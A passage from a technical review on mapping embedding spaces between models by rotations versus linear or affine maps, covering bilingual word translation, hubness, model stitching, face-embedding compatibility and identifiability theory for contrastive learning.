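| Squared error, least squares | 1.8 | 1.2 | total 3.0 |
| Standard deviation, target | 2.24 | 1.12 | ratio 2 to 1 |
| Standard deviation after rotation | 2.24 | 1.12 | ratio 2 to 1 |
| Standard deviation after least squares | 1.79 | 0.22 | ratio 8 to 1 |

The least-squares map has a quarter less error than the rotation, but it squeezes the word vectors almost onto a line, so words that differ mainly in the weak direction become hard to tell apart. For example, if the axes are aligned so that the rotation Q is the identity, a source word at (2, 1) stays there and matches its translation, which is also at (2, 1). The least-squares map sends the source word to (1.6, 0.2), which is 7° from a different target word at (2, 0) and 19° from the correct translation. Researchers who map hidden states between language models also find that lower squared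 error can come with worse retrieval.

Unlike overfitting, this shrinkage persists no matter how many anchors there are. It harms a search by angle only because some directions shrink more than others. The model's assumption that the two languages share one signal of the same shape also favours the rotation, since it leaves no real difference for a stretch to correct.

Smith and colleagues give a different argument for the rotation. If W maps source words to the target space, its transpose should map them back to where they started, and only a rotation has this property. But the argument depends on the two spaces matching exactly. With noise, the best prediction in each direction shrinks the vectors, so a word mapped there and back ends up short of its starting point.

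### Hubs and the direction of the regression

In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few target words, called hubs, are often the nearest neighbour of many source words. Shigeto and colleagues proved that least squares pulls mapped words toward the origin. This pull makes hubs more common. The squared distance from a mapped word x to a candidate y is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y. Shrinking x weakens the last term, which carries the information about the match, but leaves ‖y‖² unchanged, so candidates with short vectors gain an advantage.

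To fix this, they reversed the regression, mapping the target words into the source space and searching there, so that the regression shrinks the candidates instead of the query. They tested it by translating from Czech, German, French, Russian, Japanese and Hindi into English. Ridge regression ranked the right word first in 0.2% to 2.9% of cases in the usual direction and in 21.6% to 36.6% in the reverse direction. *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) describes the same dependence on direction when mapping between images and class descriptions in image recognition.

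Shigeto and colleagues searched by distance, which makes the effect of shrinkage especially severe. In *Generalizing and Improving Bilingual Word Embedding Mappings with a Multi-Step Framework* (2018), Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre compared the same regressions by angle, with 5,000 anchors for each of four language pairs. The scores are P@1 for translation from English, in per cent.

| Method | Italian | German | Finnish | Spanish |
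|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, source to target | 34.93 | 35.00 | 25.91 | 27.73 |
| Rotation | 36.73 | 40.80 | 28.16 | 31.07 |
| Rotation, vectors scaled to length 1 and centred | 39.27 | 41.87 | 30.62 | 31.40 |
| Least squares, target to source | 41.53 | 43.07 | 31.04 | 33.73 |
| Rotation with re-weighted target, vectors scaled to length 1 and centred | 43.80 | 44.27 | 32.79 | 36.47 |

The rotation beats the usual regression on every pair, by 1.8 to 5.8 points when the vectors are not preprocessed. But the reversed regression beats the rotation on every pair, even when the rotation has the advantage of centred vectors. So the usual regression did not do worse simply because its linear map was unrestricted.

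The noise model explains this. Its reverse map is the transpose of its forward map, so the dot product between a query and a candidate is the same in both directions. The cosine also divides by the candidate's length, which is the original length in the forward method and the length after shrinking in the reverse method. In the example with two target words, the reverse method leaves the query at (2, 1) and moves the candidates (2, 1) and (2, 0) to (1.6, 0.2) and (1.6, 0), so the correct candidate, (2, 1), is now nearer by cosine. The reverse direction also has a statistical justification. When exactly one word in a pool is the query's partner, and all are equally likely beforehand, the best choice is the candidate that makes the query most probable, and finding it requires predicting the source from the target.

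The method in the last row of the table uses the same idea. Artetxe and colleagues whitened both spaces, rotated them into a common one, and multiplied each target direction by its correlation with the matching source direction. They then restored each language's original spread. In the noise model, that correlation is the shrink factor, v/(v + s). Without the re-weighting, the procedure scored 39.47% on Italian, close to the plain rotation's score, so nearly all the gain came from the re-weighting. Re-weighting the source instead lowered the score to 38.53%. They attribute Shigeto's result to the same cause, the way cosine similarity normalises lengths.

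Rotations don't get rid of hubs. *Loss in Translation Learning Bilingual Word Mapping with a Retrieval Criterion* notes that models aligned by Procrustes still suffer from them. Conneau and colleagues therefore changed the search, using a score they called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

CSLS(x, y) = 2cos(xQ, y) − r(xQ) − r(y).

Here r is a word's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. For a given query, r(xQ) is the same for every candidate, so only r(y) affects the ranking, by penalising words that are close to many others. With a rotation fitted on a 5,000-word dictionary, CSLS raised P@1 from 77.4% to 81.4% for English to Spanish and from 22.1% to 29.3% for English to Esperanto. Both gains are larger than the 0.8-point difference between the rotation and the linear map on centred English–Italian vectors.

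### Languages and corpora that do not match

All these methods assume that word vectors in the two languages form similar shapes. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested this by linking each word to its nearest neighbours and comparing the resulting graphs. The graphs of the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations did not match. In ten random samples of English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one pair of graphs matched. This is a strict test, because moving one vector slightly can change a nearest neighbour even when a rotation still fits well.

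Their translation results are more informative. They ran the dictionary-free method of Conneau and colleagues on new languages and compared it with a rotation that started from identically spelled words.

| Language pair | P@1, no dictionary | P@1, identical words as first anchors |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89% | 82.62% |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06% | 46.56% |
| English–Greek | 0.07% | 42.96% |
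| English–Estonian | 0.00% | 31.45% |
| English–Finnish | 0.09% | 28.01% |

A rotation with better anchors gets 28% to 43% of the words right on the pairs that scored near zero, so much of the failure lay in the search for anchors. That search was also unstable. In about one run in ten, the dictionary-free method worked about as well for Estonian, Finnish and Greek as for Turkish, where it normally scored 33%. The rotation still does far worse on these pairs than on Spanish.

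Translation accuracy depends on the training text as well as the language. For English–Italian, Conneau and colleagues raised the rotation's P@1 from 44.9% to 63.7% by switching to vectors trained on Wikipedia. They attribute only about two points of the gain to the new training method and the rest to the change of corpora. They guess that the Wikipedias of different languages use words in similar combinations. Søgaard and colleagues found that the dictionary-free method did much worse when the two corpora came from different domains, such as parliamentary debates and medical texts, or when different algorithms had produced the vectors.

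Linear maps and rotations both translate less accurately when the corpora are small or the words are rare. When Mikolov and colleagues translated words ranked 15,000 to 19,000 by frequency, the correct translation was among the top five about 60% of the time with vectors from their large corpora, but only 25% with vectors from the small ones. In the English–Italian tests of Smith and colleagues, the rotation translated 63.7% of the 5,000 most common words correctly and 17.3% of those ranked between 100,000 and 200,000. The figures for least squares were 60.7% and 14.7%.

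In *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019) measured the mismatch between languages by estimating the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which is how far the worst-matched word vector lies from its nearest neighbour in the other language after the best distance-preserving alignment. For the 5,000 most frequent words of each language, the estimate was 0.17 for English–French, 0.20 for English–Spanish, 0.44 for English–Russian and 0.92 for English–Korean. Larger distances went with lower translation accuracy, with a correlation of magnitude 0.87 for the dictionary-free rotation and 0.74 for RCSLS, a method that relaxes the rotation constraint. The distance therefore seems to measure partly how hard a language pair is for any linear map.

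RCSLS, the method proposed in *Loss in Translation*, chooses the map that gives the known translations the best CSLS scores. Patra and colleagues' method, BLISS, encourages the map to be orthogonal but doesn't require it. It rewards a map if applying it and then its transpose brings a word's vector back close to its starting direction. On the benchmark of Conneau and colleagues, the fitted rotation with CSLS had scored 81.1% from English to French, 81.4% to Spanish and 51.7% to Russian. RCSLS scored 83.3%, 84.1% and 57.9%, and the stronger version of BLISS scored 83.9%, 84.3% and 57.1%.

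The gain is largest for Russian, the most distant of the three, as one would expect if the constraint does more harm where shapes differ. But RCSLS also trains the map for the same score that the test uses, and it draws on the whole vocabulary, so relaxing the constraint can't explain the entire gain. The Finnish results also suggest that the constraint is only part of the problem. Søgaard and colleagues rated English and Finnish as the least similar of the pairs they compared, yet in the four-language comparison the rotation still beat forward least squares on that pair, by 28.16% to 25.91%. And RCSLS reached only 37.5% for English to Korean, so most of the difficulty remained even with the constraint relaxed.

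## How much accuracy is lost when image and text encoders are joined by a rotation?

Researchers usually judge a map between image or text encoders by its stitched accuracy. In the main comparison, by Maiorca and colleagues (2023), a rotation and an affine map each lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on average. The similarity between these losses depends on how they prepared the vectors and fitted the maps. In later tests on other models, a rotation did far worse than a linear map for some pairs.

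### Do the angles agree?

Moschella and colleagues began this line of work in 2022 with relative representations, the lists of cosine similarities to anchors described earlier. The method assumes that retraining a network preserves the angle between any two of its vectors. Shifting all the vectors by the same amount would change these angles, but the normalisation layers in many networks keep the vectors roughly centred.

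They tested the assumption on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, which were trained on different text. For about 20,000 shared words, the average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01 before conversion and 0.86 after conversion with 300 random anchors. A word's closest match in the other set was usually the same word. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the same word always comes first, was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. The angles were similar enough to identify a word, but they were not the same. A word's ten nearest neighbours in the two sets had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.34 or 0.39, depending on the direction.

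Agreement also depended on how accurate the networks were. Moschella and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks to classify the nodes of a graph and compared each with one accurate reference network. The more accurate networks tended to have relative representations closer to the reference network's. Over the course of training, the correlation between similarity and accuracy averaged 0.955 among networks that reached at least 50% accuracy. A rotation should therefore work best between two models that both do the task well.

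*Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) still relies on the assumption about angles to fit a rotation with few or no anchors, and finds that the shapes of the two latent spaces often suffice to determine the map.

### Nine classification tasks

Maiorca and colleagues tested fitted maps on pretrained encoders that differed in architecture and training data, where the argument from random starting weights gives little reason to expect a rotation. They used six image encoders, most of them vision transformers, and seven text encoders, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. For each encoder and dataset, they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries. They then gave each classifier the mapped vectors from every other encoder for the same kind of data. They chose the anchors at random, using about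 as many as the space had dimensions.

Before fitting, they rescaled every coordinate of both spaces to mean 0 and variance 1 on the anchors, and after the map they undid the target's rescaling. They compared four maps:

- an affine map, fitted by gradient descent
- a linear map, fitted by least squares
- the polar factor of that linear map, meaning the rotation that remains after removing its stretch
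- the Procrustes rotation.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over encoder pairs and five runs per pair. The last row gives unweighted means of the nine scores.

| Dataset | Own encoder | No map | Relative | Affine | Linear | Polar factor | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 95 | 16 | 80 | 92 | 88 | 90 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 coarse classes) | 85 | 11 | 54 | 78 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
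| CIFAR-100 (100 fine classes) | 76 | 7 | 30 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 71 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88 | 15 | 63 | 86 | 83 | 82 | 85 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96 | 15 | 50 | 94 | 89 | 81 | 91 |
| TREC (questions) | 87 | 20 | 36 | 82 | 74 | 57 | 79 |
| AG News (news topics) | 73 | 25 | 39 | 65 | 62 | 61 | 66 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 78 | 7 | 16 | 66 | 62 | 57 | 66 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 61 | 50 | 51 | 59 | 57 | 56 | 59 |
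| Average | 82.1 | 18.4 | 46.6 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 69.4 | 76.8 |

Without a map, the classifiers performed close to chance. With the rotation, their accuracy was on average 5.3 points lower than with vectors from their own encoder. The loss ranged from 2 points on CIFAR-10 and IMDB to 12 on DBpedia. The affine map lost 5.4 points on average; it was 3 points better than the rotation on MNIST and TREC, and 3 points worse on the fine classes of CIFAR-100. The rotation's standard deviation across pairs and runs was between 2 and 22 points, so these differences are weak evidence that either map is better.

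The result held when Maiorca and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small three-layer neural network. The rotation scored 93% on CIFAR-10, 62% on the fine classes of CIFAR-100 and 88% on MNIST, while the affine map scored 93%, 59% and 92%. On the four text datasets, the two maps scored within a point of each other.

They concluded that the map relating these encoders is mostly orthogonal, for two reasons. First, the strictest and the loosest class of map did best. Second, replacing the least-squares map with its polar factor changed little, which suggested that the map had hardly any stretch. Their table only partly supports the second reason. Removing the stretch raised accuracy on the three CIFAR tasks but lowered it from 89% to 81% on MNIST and from 74% to 57% on TREC.

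### What the scaling contributes

Rescaling every coordinate before and after a rotation makes the whole map more than a rotation. Let D_X and D_Y be diagonal matrices that hold the standard deviations of the source and target coordinates, and let Q be the fitted rotation. A source vector x then goes to

(x − x̄) D_X⁻¹ Q D_Y + ȳ.

The linear part, D_X⁻¹QD_Y, can stretch the vectors along the coordinate axes of both spaces. In the earlier example with four anchors, the best rotation from a circle to an ellipse left a squared error of 2. Rescaling the coordinates turns the ellipse into a circle, and a quarter turn then fits the anchors exactly. This works only because the ellipse's axes line up with the coordinate axes, which is relevant to the question of privileged bases.

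Maiorca and colleagues also ran the nine tasks with a different preparation, scaling each vector to length 1 without adjusting its coordinates individually. These are the scores in per cent.

| Dataset | Affine | Linear | Polar factor | Rotation | Change in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93 | 78 | 88 | 91 | −2 |
| CIFAR-100, coarse | 79 | 65 | 73 | 79 | −2 |
| CIFAR-100, fine | 69 | 52 | 62 | 68 | −3 |
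| Fashion-MNIST | 86 | 65 | 83 | 84 | −1 |
| MNIST | 94 | 61 | 90 | 90 | −1 |
| TREC | 82 | 44 | 74 | 77 | −2 |
| AG News | 66 | 56 | 62 | 64 | −2 |
| DBpedia | 66 | 44 | 62 | 60 | −6 |
| IMDB | 59 | 55 | 58 | 59 | 0 |
| Average | 77.1 | 57.8 | 72.4 | 74.7 | −2.1 |

The rotation no longer beats the affine map on any task, and it scores 2.4 points lower on average. Maiorca and colleagues suggest that text encoders store information in the length of their vectors, such as how common a word is, and that normalising removes it. But the affine map used the same normalised vectors and lost nothing on any text dataset. A more likely reason is that the affine map can still stretch the space to match the target, while the preparation no longer does this for the rotation. The missing shift may also contribute, because scaling vectors to length 1 does not centre them.

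The linear and polar-factor columns in this table may be swapped. The polar-factor scores match the earlier table's linear scores to within a point on all nine tasks. The linear scores should barely have changed between the tables, because with enough anchors least squares fits the same map whether or not the coordinates are rescaled first. The comparison between the rotation and the affine map is not affected.

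Normalised targets also require a decoder that tolerates a change of scale. If a classifier computes Wx + b, multiplying its input by a positive number α gives αWx + b. The ranking of the classes stays the same unless b decides it, which becomes less likely as α grows. In experiments by Maiorca and colleagues, rescaling the vectors inside RoBERTa made almost no difference to accuracy once α passed a threshold. Small networks with ReLU or tanh units also tolerated rescaling, but a network with cosine units did not. Adding one overall scale to the rotation should therefore matter little for most classifiers.

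### What the fitting method contributes

The affine and linear columns of the main table differ by 4.5 points on average, but the class of map can't be the reason. The rescaled anchors are centred, so the linear least-squares map is already the best affine fit to them, and an affine map trained by gradient descent can't fit them any better. The trained map did better on new inputs, probably because gradient descent stopped before reaching the exact optimum. Directions in which the anchors vary little take the longest to fit, so stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. Plain least squares has no such regularization, and it is least stable when there are about as many anchors as dimensions.

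The rotation's lead over the linear map is therefore mostly evidence that the linear map needed regularisation. The rotation matches the better-fitted affine map with per-coordinate scaling and does slightly worse without it.

In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) moved the weight changes that an image model had learned for a task into a wider model, using maps between the two models' activations fitted on a few batches of data. The wider model's average accuracy on eight datasets was 58.8% before the transfer. With a single batch, Procrustes maps raised it to 64.6%, whereas unregularised least squares lowered it to 42.4% and penalised least squares gave 57.7%. With five batches, penalised least squares reached 60.3%, still below the Procrustes result with one. Rinaldi and colleagues attribute part of the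 advantage to the fact that rotations preserve the size of the weight change, which matters less when one maps only vectors.

### From text to images

Stitching across modalities can even raise accuracy. Maiorca and colleagues separately encoded the text and the picture of each article in N24News, a news dataset. They fitted rotations using 2,000 text-picture pairs as anchors, then fed the mapped text vectors to classifiers trained on pictures. Some of these classifiers were more accurate on the mapped text vectors than on pictures. Text encoders were generally better sources than image encoders. Maiorca and colleagues attribute this to the broader data used to train language models, but an article's topic may simply be easier to tell from its text than from its picture.

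A decoder can be more accurate with another model's encoder than with its own if the other encoder carries enough extra information about the task to make up for what the map loses. The decoder's accuracy with its own encoder is therefore a benchmark, not a strict upper limit. Stitched accuracy across modalities depends on the quality of both the source encoder and the map.

### Reconstructing images

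An image generator needs more precise input than a classifier. Maiorca and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders that were identical except for their random seeds. They mapped one encoder's vectors into the other's latent space and rebuilt the images with the other's decoder, using 1,000 anchors for spaces of 500 dimensions. In a further test, they mixed autoencoders with 250 and 500 dimensions and used 500 anchors. For CIFAR-10, the table shows the cosine similarity between mapped and true target vectors and the mean squared error between original and rebuilt images.

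| Map | Cosine, equal sizes | Image error, equal sizes | Cosine, mixed sizes | Image error, mixed sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.34 | – | – |
| Affine | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Linear | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Polar factor | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

With equal sizes, the rebuilt images looked almost the same under all four maps. On MNIST, the cosine similarity was 0.94 for the affine map and 0.90 for the rotation, but the image error was 0.02 for both. Maiorca and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are related by a wider class of maps than rotations, which the latent vectors support more clearly than the images do. With mixed sizes, the rotation's image error was nearly twice that of the affine map. The linear map collapsed in the same test, again because of fitting, since the affine map had the same anchors and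 kept its accuracy.

The spread of the two clouds explains why mixed sizes are hard for a rotation. Let s₁, s₂, … and t₁, t₂, … be the singular values of the centred anchor matrices X and Y, in decreasing order. They measure how widely each cloud spreads along its main directions. A standard result, von Neumann's trace inequality, implies that the singular values of XᵀY sum to at most s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + …. Putting this into the earlier formula for the error of the best rotation gives

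‖XQ − Y‖² ≥ (s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + ….

A 250-dimensional cloud of points padded with zeros to 500 dimensions has no spread in the added 250 directions. If the 500-dimensional cloud has spread in all of its directions, no rotation can match the two.

In *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, Lähner and Moeller (2024) reached a similar conclusion for other networks trained from scratch. They found that methods that assume a distance-preserving relation do worse than a simple linear map. They compared training runs of one architecture, and also different architectures trained for the same task. They focused on models trained end to end, which are closer to these autoencoders than to large pretrained encoders with a classifier on top.

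Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) also questioned the assumption about angles in *From Bricks to Bridges*. They trained five copies each of four kinds of autoencoder and computed relative representations with several similarity measures. Unlike cosine similarity, some of these measures can change under a rotation. One example is Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. No single measure gave the best agreement between copies across all architectures and datasets, and the same was true of pretrained image and text encoders. This evidence is indirect because the test compares similarity measures and does not fit a map. But if the copies differed only by an exact rotation, cosine similarity would have given perfect agreement.

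### Inner layers, and maps trained on the task

All the encoders above were cut near their output. In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues had already stitched inner layers of the convolutional classifiers mentioned earlier, and the Procrustes rotation matched least squares on later layers. A convolutional layer produces a vector at each position in the image, and they applied one matrix at all positions. Each image supplies many anchors, so a shortage of anchors is unlikely to have limited least squares.

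Csiszárik and colleagues improved on both directly fitted maps by training a linear map through the frozen decoder, starting from the least-squares solution, so that the stitched network would reproduce the decoder's usual outputs. In ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer network, this restored almost all of the original accuracy at most layers, and 80% of it in the worst case, after the first layer. With least squares alone, accuracy held up fairly well at some middle layers but collapsed at several others. So a linear map that preserved accuracy often existed even where minimising squared error failed to find it.

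A map trained on the task can succeed by producing vectors unlike the decoder's usual input, so its accuracy is poor evidence that two latent spaces are alike. Balogh and Jelasity showed this in 2024 with ten copies each of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-Ti, a small transformer. They used stitched accuracy to find the layer most similar to a given one. Within a single network, every layer should be most similar to itself. Directly fitted maps identified the right layer in every case, while maps trained on the task did so in only 64% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24% for ViT-Ti.

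Each layer of a network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another copy of that network. For ResNet-18, choosing the layer by stitched accuracy gave the right match in 66% of cases with directly fitted maps and 35% with maps trained on the task.

On the same check, the error of the best rotation identified the right ResNet-18 layer in only 19% of cases, compared with 92.5% for the error of the least-squares map. This may be partly because Balogh and Jelasity did not correct the rotation's error for the overall size of the activations, which can differ between layers. For ViT-Ti, no method identified the right layer more than 35% of the time.

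### Face recognition

In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (April 2026), Rubab, Tong and Ross tested plain rotations, with no rescaling of coordinates, on a wider range of models: four built for face recognition and ten general image or image-text models. They scaled every vector to length 1, centred both spaces and fitted a rotation, a least-squares map and a ridge map. Because of the centring, the least-squares map stands in for an affine map.

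The score is the percentage of mapped face vectors whose nearest vector in the target space, by angle, belongs to the same person. No person appeared in both the anchors and the test. The table shows results for maps fitted and tested on CFP, a set of 5,000 posed photographs, and on a sample of 52,875 photographs from CASIA-WebFace. The last two columns show results for maps fitted on CFP and tested on LFW, a set of news photographs.

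| Source → target | CFP, rotation | CFP, linear | WebFace, rotation | WebFace, linear | CFP to LFW, rotation | CFP to LFW, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace → AdaFace | 98.5 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| AdaFace → KPRPE | 78.0 | 83.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 89.3 |
| KPRPE → MagFace | 76.7 | 82.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 86.8 |
| CLIP → ALIGN | 94.6 | 94.1 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 64.7 | 60.4 |
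| BLIP-2 → LLaVA | 98.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 94.5 |
| DINOv2 → ViT | 81.6 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 81.5 | 56.1 | 51.0 |
| SAM → InternVL3 | 11.5 | 63.6 | 4.4 | 39.8 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Florence-2 → Kosmos-2 | 54.3 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 97.2 | 14.8 | 58.6 |

Without a map, every pair scored below 1%. For the face recognition models paired in the top three rows, the rotation lost no accuracy on WebFace and up to 6 points on CFP. For the next three pairs, accuracy rose or fell by at most about 4 points. The last two pairs lost much more. From Florence-2, a model for many vision tasks, to the image-text model Kosmos-2, the rotation lost 38 points on CFP and 47 on WebFace. From SAM, which divides images into segments, it lost 52 points on CFP and 35 on WebFace.

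Overfitting can't explain these two gaps, because it would hurt the linear map more. A ridge map is the least-squares map with each source direction multiplied by v/(v + α), where v is the sum of the anchors' squared coordinates along that direction, so it shrinks directions with small v the most. Rubab and colleagues set α to 0.1. For most pairs this changed little, but from SAM to InternVL3 it cut accuracy on CFP from 63.6% to 17.7%, not far above the rotation's score. Much of the linear map's advantage therefore seems to come from directions in which SAM's vectors hardly vary. The linear map can magnify these directions enough to affect the angles used in the search, whereas a rotation leaves them small. If so, SAM encodes what distinguishes one person from another, but at a much smaller scale relative to everything else than InternVL3 does.

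When the test photographs came from another dataset, the ranking changed, and the rotation did better than the linear map on six of the eight pairs, by 0.2 to 8.3 points. The linear map's extra freedom seems to have let it fit features specific to posed photographs. The pattern is less clear when the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. At a threshold that accepts 1% of mismatched pairs, the linear map accepted 55.7% of true matches from CLIP to ALIGN and the rotation 51.1%, but from BLIP-2 to LLaVA the rotation accepted 95.1% and the linear map 90.7%.

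Accuracy also depended on the direction of the map. Swapping source and target changed the score by 15.7 points on average and by more than 49 in extreme cases. Rubab and colleagues explain this partly by the number of dimensions, since SAM's space has only 256, and partly by how well the target model separates people. A map can bring a vector close to its true partner and still fail if other people's vectors are just as close in the target space.

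### Stretching after whitening

*SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, May 2026) is the largest collection of latent spaces for such tests, with vectors from 1,697 pretrained image models on eight datasets. Its own comparison of maps covers only a few pairs of transformer models on CIFAR-10 and does not include a plain rotation. It compares a least-squares map between whitened spaces with canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and a method based on cluster averages, varying the number of dimensions each map could use. The least-squares map had the lowest error and the highest classification accuracy for every pair and every number of dimensions.

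This tests rotations indirectly, because CCA rotates the whitened vectors. Up to a constant factor, whitening makes XᵀX the identity, and the singular values in XᵀY = UΣVᵀ are the correlations between matched directions of the two spaces, which lie between 0 and 1. The least-squares map is then UΣVᵀ, and the best rotation is UVᵀ. When the two spaces have the same number of dimensions and CCA keeps them all, the map that Pandolfo and colleagues use applies this rotation and then restores the target's original spread.

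The two maps differ only in Σ, which shrinks each direction more when the models agree on it less. This shrinkage lowers squared error by design, but here it also improved classification. In word translation, the same kind of shrinkage in the source vectors made retrieval worse. Whitening probably explains the difference. It scales up directions that hold mostly noise until they have the same variance as the others, and a rotation passes that noise to the decoder without shrinking it. The result is a reason not to whiten before rotating, but it provides little evidence about rotations between unwhitened spaces.

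Pandolfo and colleagues also measured the shape of each cloud, including its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry its variance. Rotating a cloud or scaling it uniformly doesn't change its effective rank. Effective rank was higher in models trained on a larger version of the ImageNet photo collection than in matched models trained on a smaller one, and higher in large models than in small models of the same family. Further training on a smaller dataset lowered it. By the inequality for singular values, a rotation between two models with different effective ranks must leave some error, however many anchors one uses. The loss in accuracy may still be small, as it was for most of the pretrained encoders that Maiorca and colleagues stitched.

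## Why do separately trained image-text models differ by little more than a rotation?

A rotation between CLIP and ALIGN, two of the models in the face tests, did about as well as a linear map, and their training gives a reason to expect that. Both models learned from pictures paired with captions. Each has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which both scale their vectors to length 1. Training, called contrastive learning, raises the dot product f(x)·g(y) between a picture x and its own caption y, and lowers it for the captions of other pictures.

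The training loss depends on the vectors only through these dot products. Rotating all image and text vectors by the same Q changes none of them, so the orientation is left to chance. But some stretches also leave the loss unchanged. For any invertible matrix A,

f(x)A · g(y)(Aᵀ)⁻¹ = f(x) · g(y),

so one could stretch the image vectors along some direction, shrink the text vectors to compensate, and keep every dot product. Only the fixed length of the vectors stands in the way. Several theorems, known as identifiability results, work out how much freedom training leaves under different assumptions.

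### Softmax models are fixed up to a linear map

The weakest assumptions come from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. They consider models that choose among candidates y with the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all candidates y′. This formula, the softmax, covers many kinds of model. In a classifier, y is a label and g(y) is its set of weights in the last layer. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the preceding text and y the next token.

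Suppose two such models, (f, g) and (f̃, g̃), have d dimensions each and give exactly the same probabilities. Dividing one candidate's probability by another's cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)) = f̃(x)·(g̃(y₁) − g̃(y₂)).

The differences within d such pairs of candidates form the columns of two matrices, L and L̃, one for each model. Then f(x)L = f̃(x)L̃. If both matrices are invertible, f̃(x) = f(x)LL̃⁻¹, so the same linear map, LL̃⁻¹, takes f(x) to f̃(x) for every input x.

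Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that L and L̃ be invertible the diversity condition. It requires at least d + 1 candidates, so a language model with tens of thousands of tokens can satisfy it, but a classifier with 100 classes and 512-dimensional features can't. The assumption of equal probabilities is harder to meet, because it describes models trained perfectly on unlimited data. In their experiments, separately trained models came closer to being linearly related with more data, larger networks and longer training. The theorem doesn't imply that this linear map is a rotation.

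### Spheres and Gaussians leave only a rotation

Stronger assumptions about the data can remove the stretch. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, imagine that an unknown process produces each observation from a vector z of hidden factors, such as an object's position and the lighting. They assume the following:

- The factors are spread uniformly over a unit sphere, and different factors always produce different observations.
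- The two members of a matching pair have similar factors. Given one member's factors z̃, the density of the other's is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere called von Mises–Fisher.
- The encoder is smooth, flexible enough to match this distribution, and puts its output on a sphere of the same dimension.
- Training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, with infinitely many non-matching examples to compare against.

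Let h(z) be the encoder's vector for the observation that z produces. With infinitely many non-matching examples, the loss measures how far the true distribution of z's partner z̃ is from the distribution the encoder implies. The implied distribution is proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ), where the temperature τ scales the dot products. The loss is smallest when the two distributions agree, which makes h(z)·h(z̃) proportional to z·z̃. By the same reasoning as in the inner-product lemma, a map that keeps all dot products up to a constant is a rotation with one overall scale. Two encoders that both reach this optimum therefore produce rotated and scaled copies of the same factors, so their vectors differ from each other only by a rotation and a scale.

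The rotation result depends on the latent space being a sphere. When Zimmermann and colleagues replace the sphere with a box or another convex region and adapt the loss, they prove recovery only up to an affine map, which is a weaker result than a rotation. They also report that the learned representation is still affinely related to the true factors in simulations that badly violate their assumptions. Their theory assumes that a single process generates both members of a pair, but images and captions are produced in different ways. For that case, Daunhawer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that contrastive learning recovers the factors shared by the two modalities as a block, without separating them.

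A rotation can also arise without a sphere. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two views of the same content, such as nearby video frames, while keeping the overall distribution of vectors close to a standard Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume N independent hidden factors with a standard normal distribution, and a second view with factors

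z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is independent standard normal noise and ρ is a correlation between 0 and 1. The encoder has N outputs, which must follow a standard Gaussian exactly. Under these conditions the expected squared distance between the two views' vectors is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this minimum only if h(z) = zQ for some rotation Q.

The proof splits each output into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts. The part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ between the two views. If ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic part and 0.73 for the cubic part, so any non-linearity makes the outputs for the two views less alike. The best encoder is therefore linear. The factors and the outputs both have identity covariance, so a linear map zA from the factors to the outputs must satisfy AᵀA = I, which makes it a rotation.

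Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent factors, additive noise and the same distribution in both views, only Gaussian factors guarantee that every optimal encoder is linear. When training falls short of the optimum, the squared distance from the best rotation is at most D + (ε + D)², where D is the excess loss divided by 2ρ(1 − ρ) and ε measures how far the output covariance is from the identity. For example, with ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0, an excess loss of 0.018 gives D = 0.1 and an error of at most 0.11, summed over all N coordinates.

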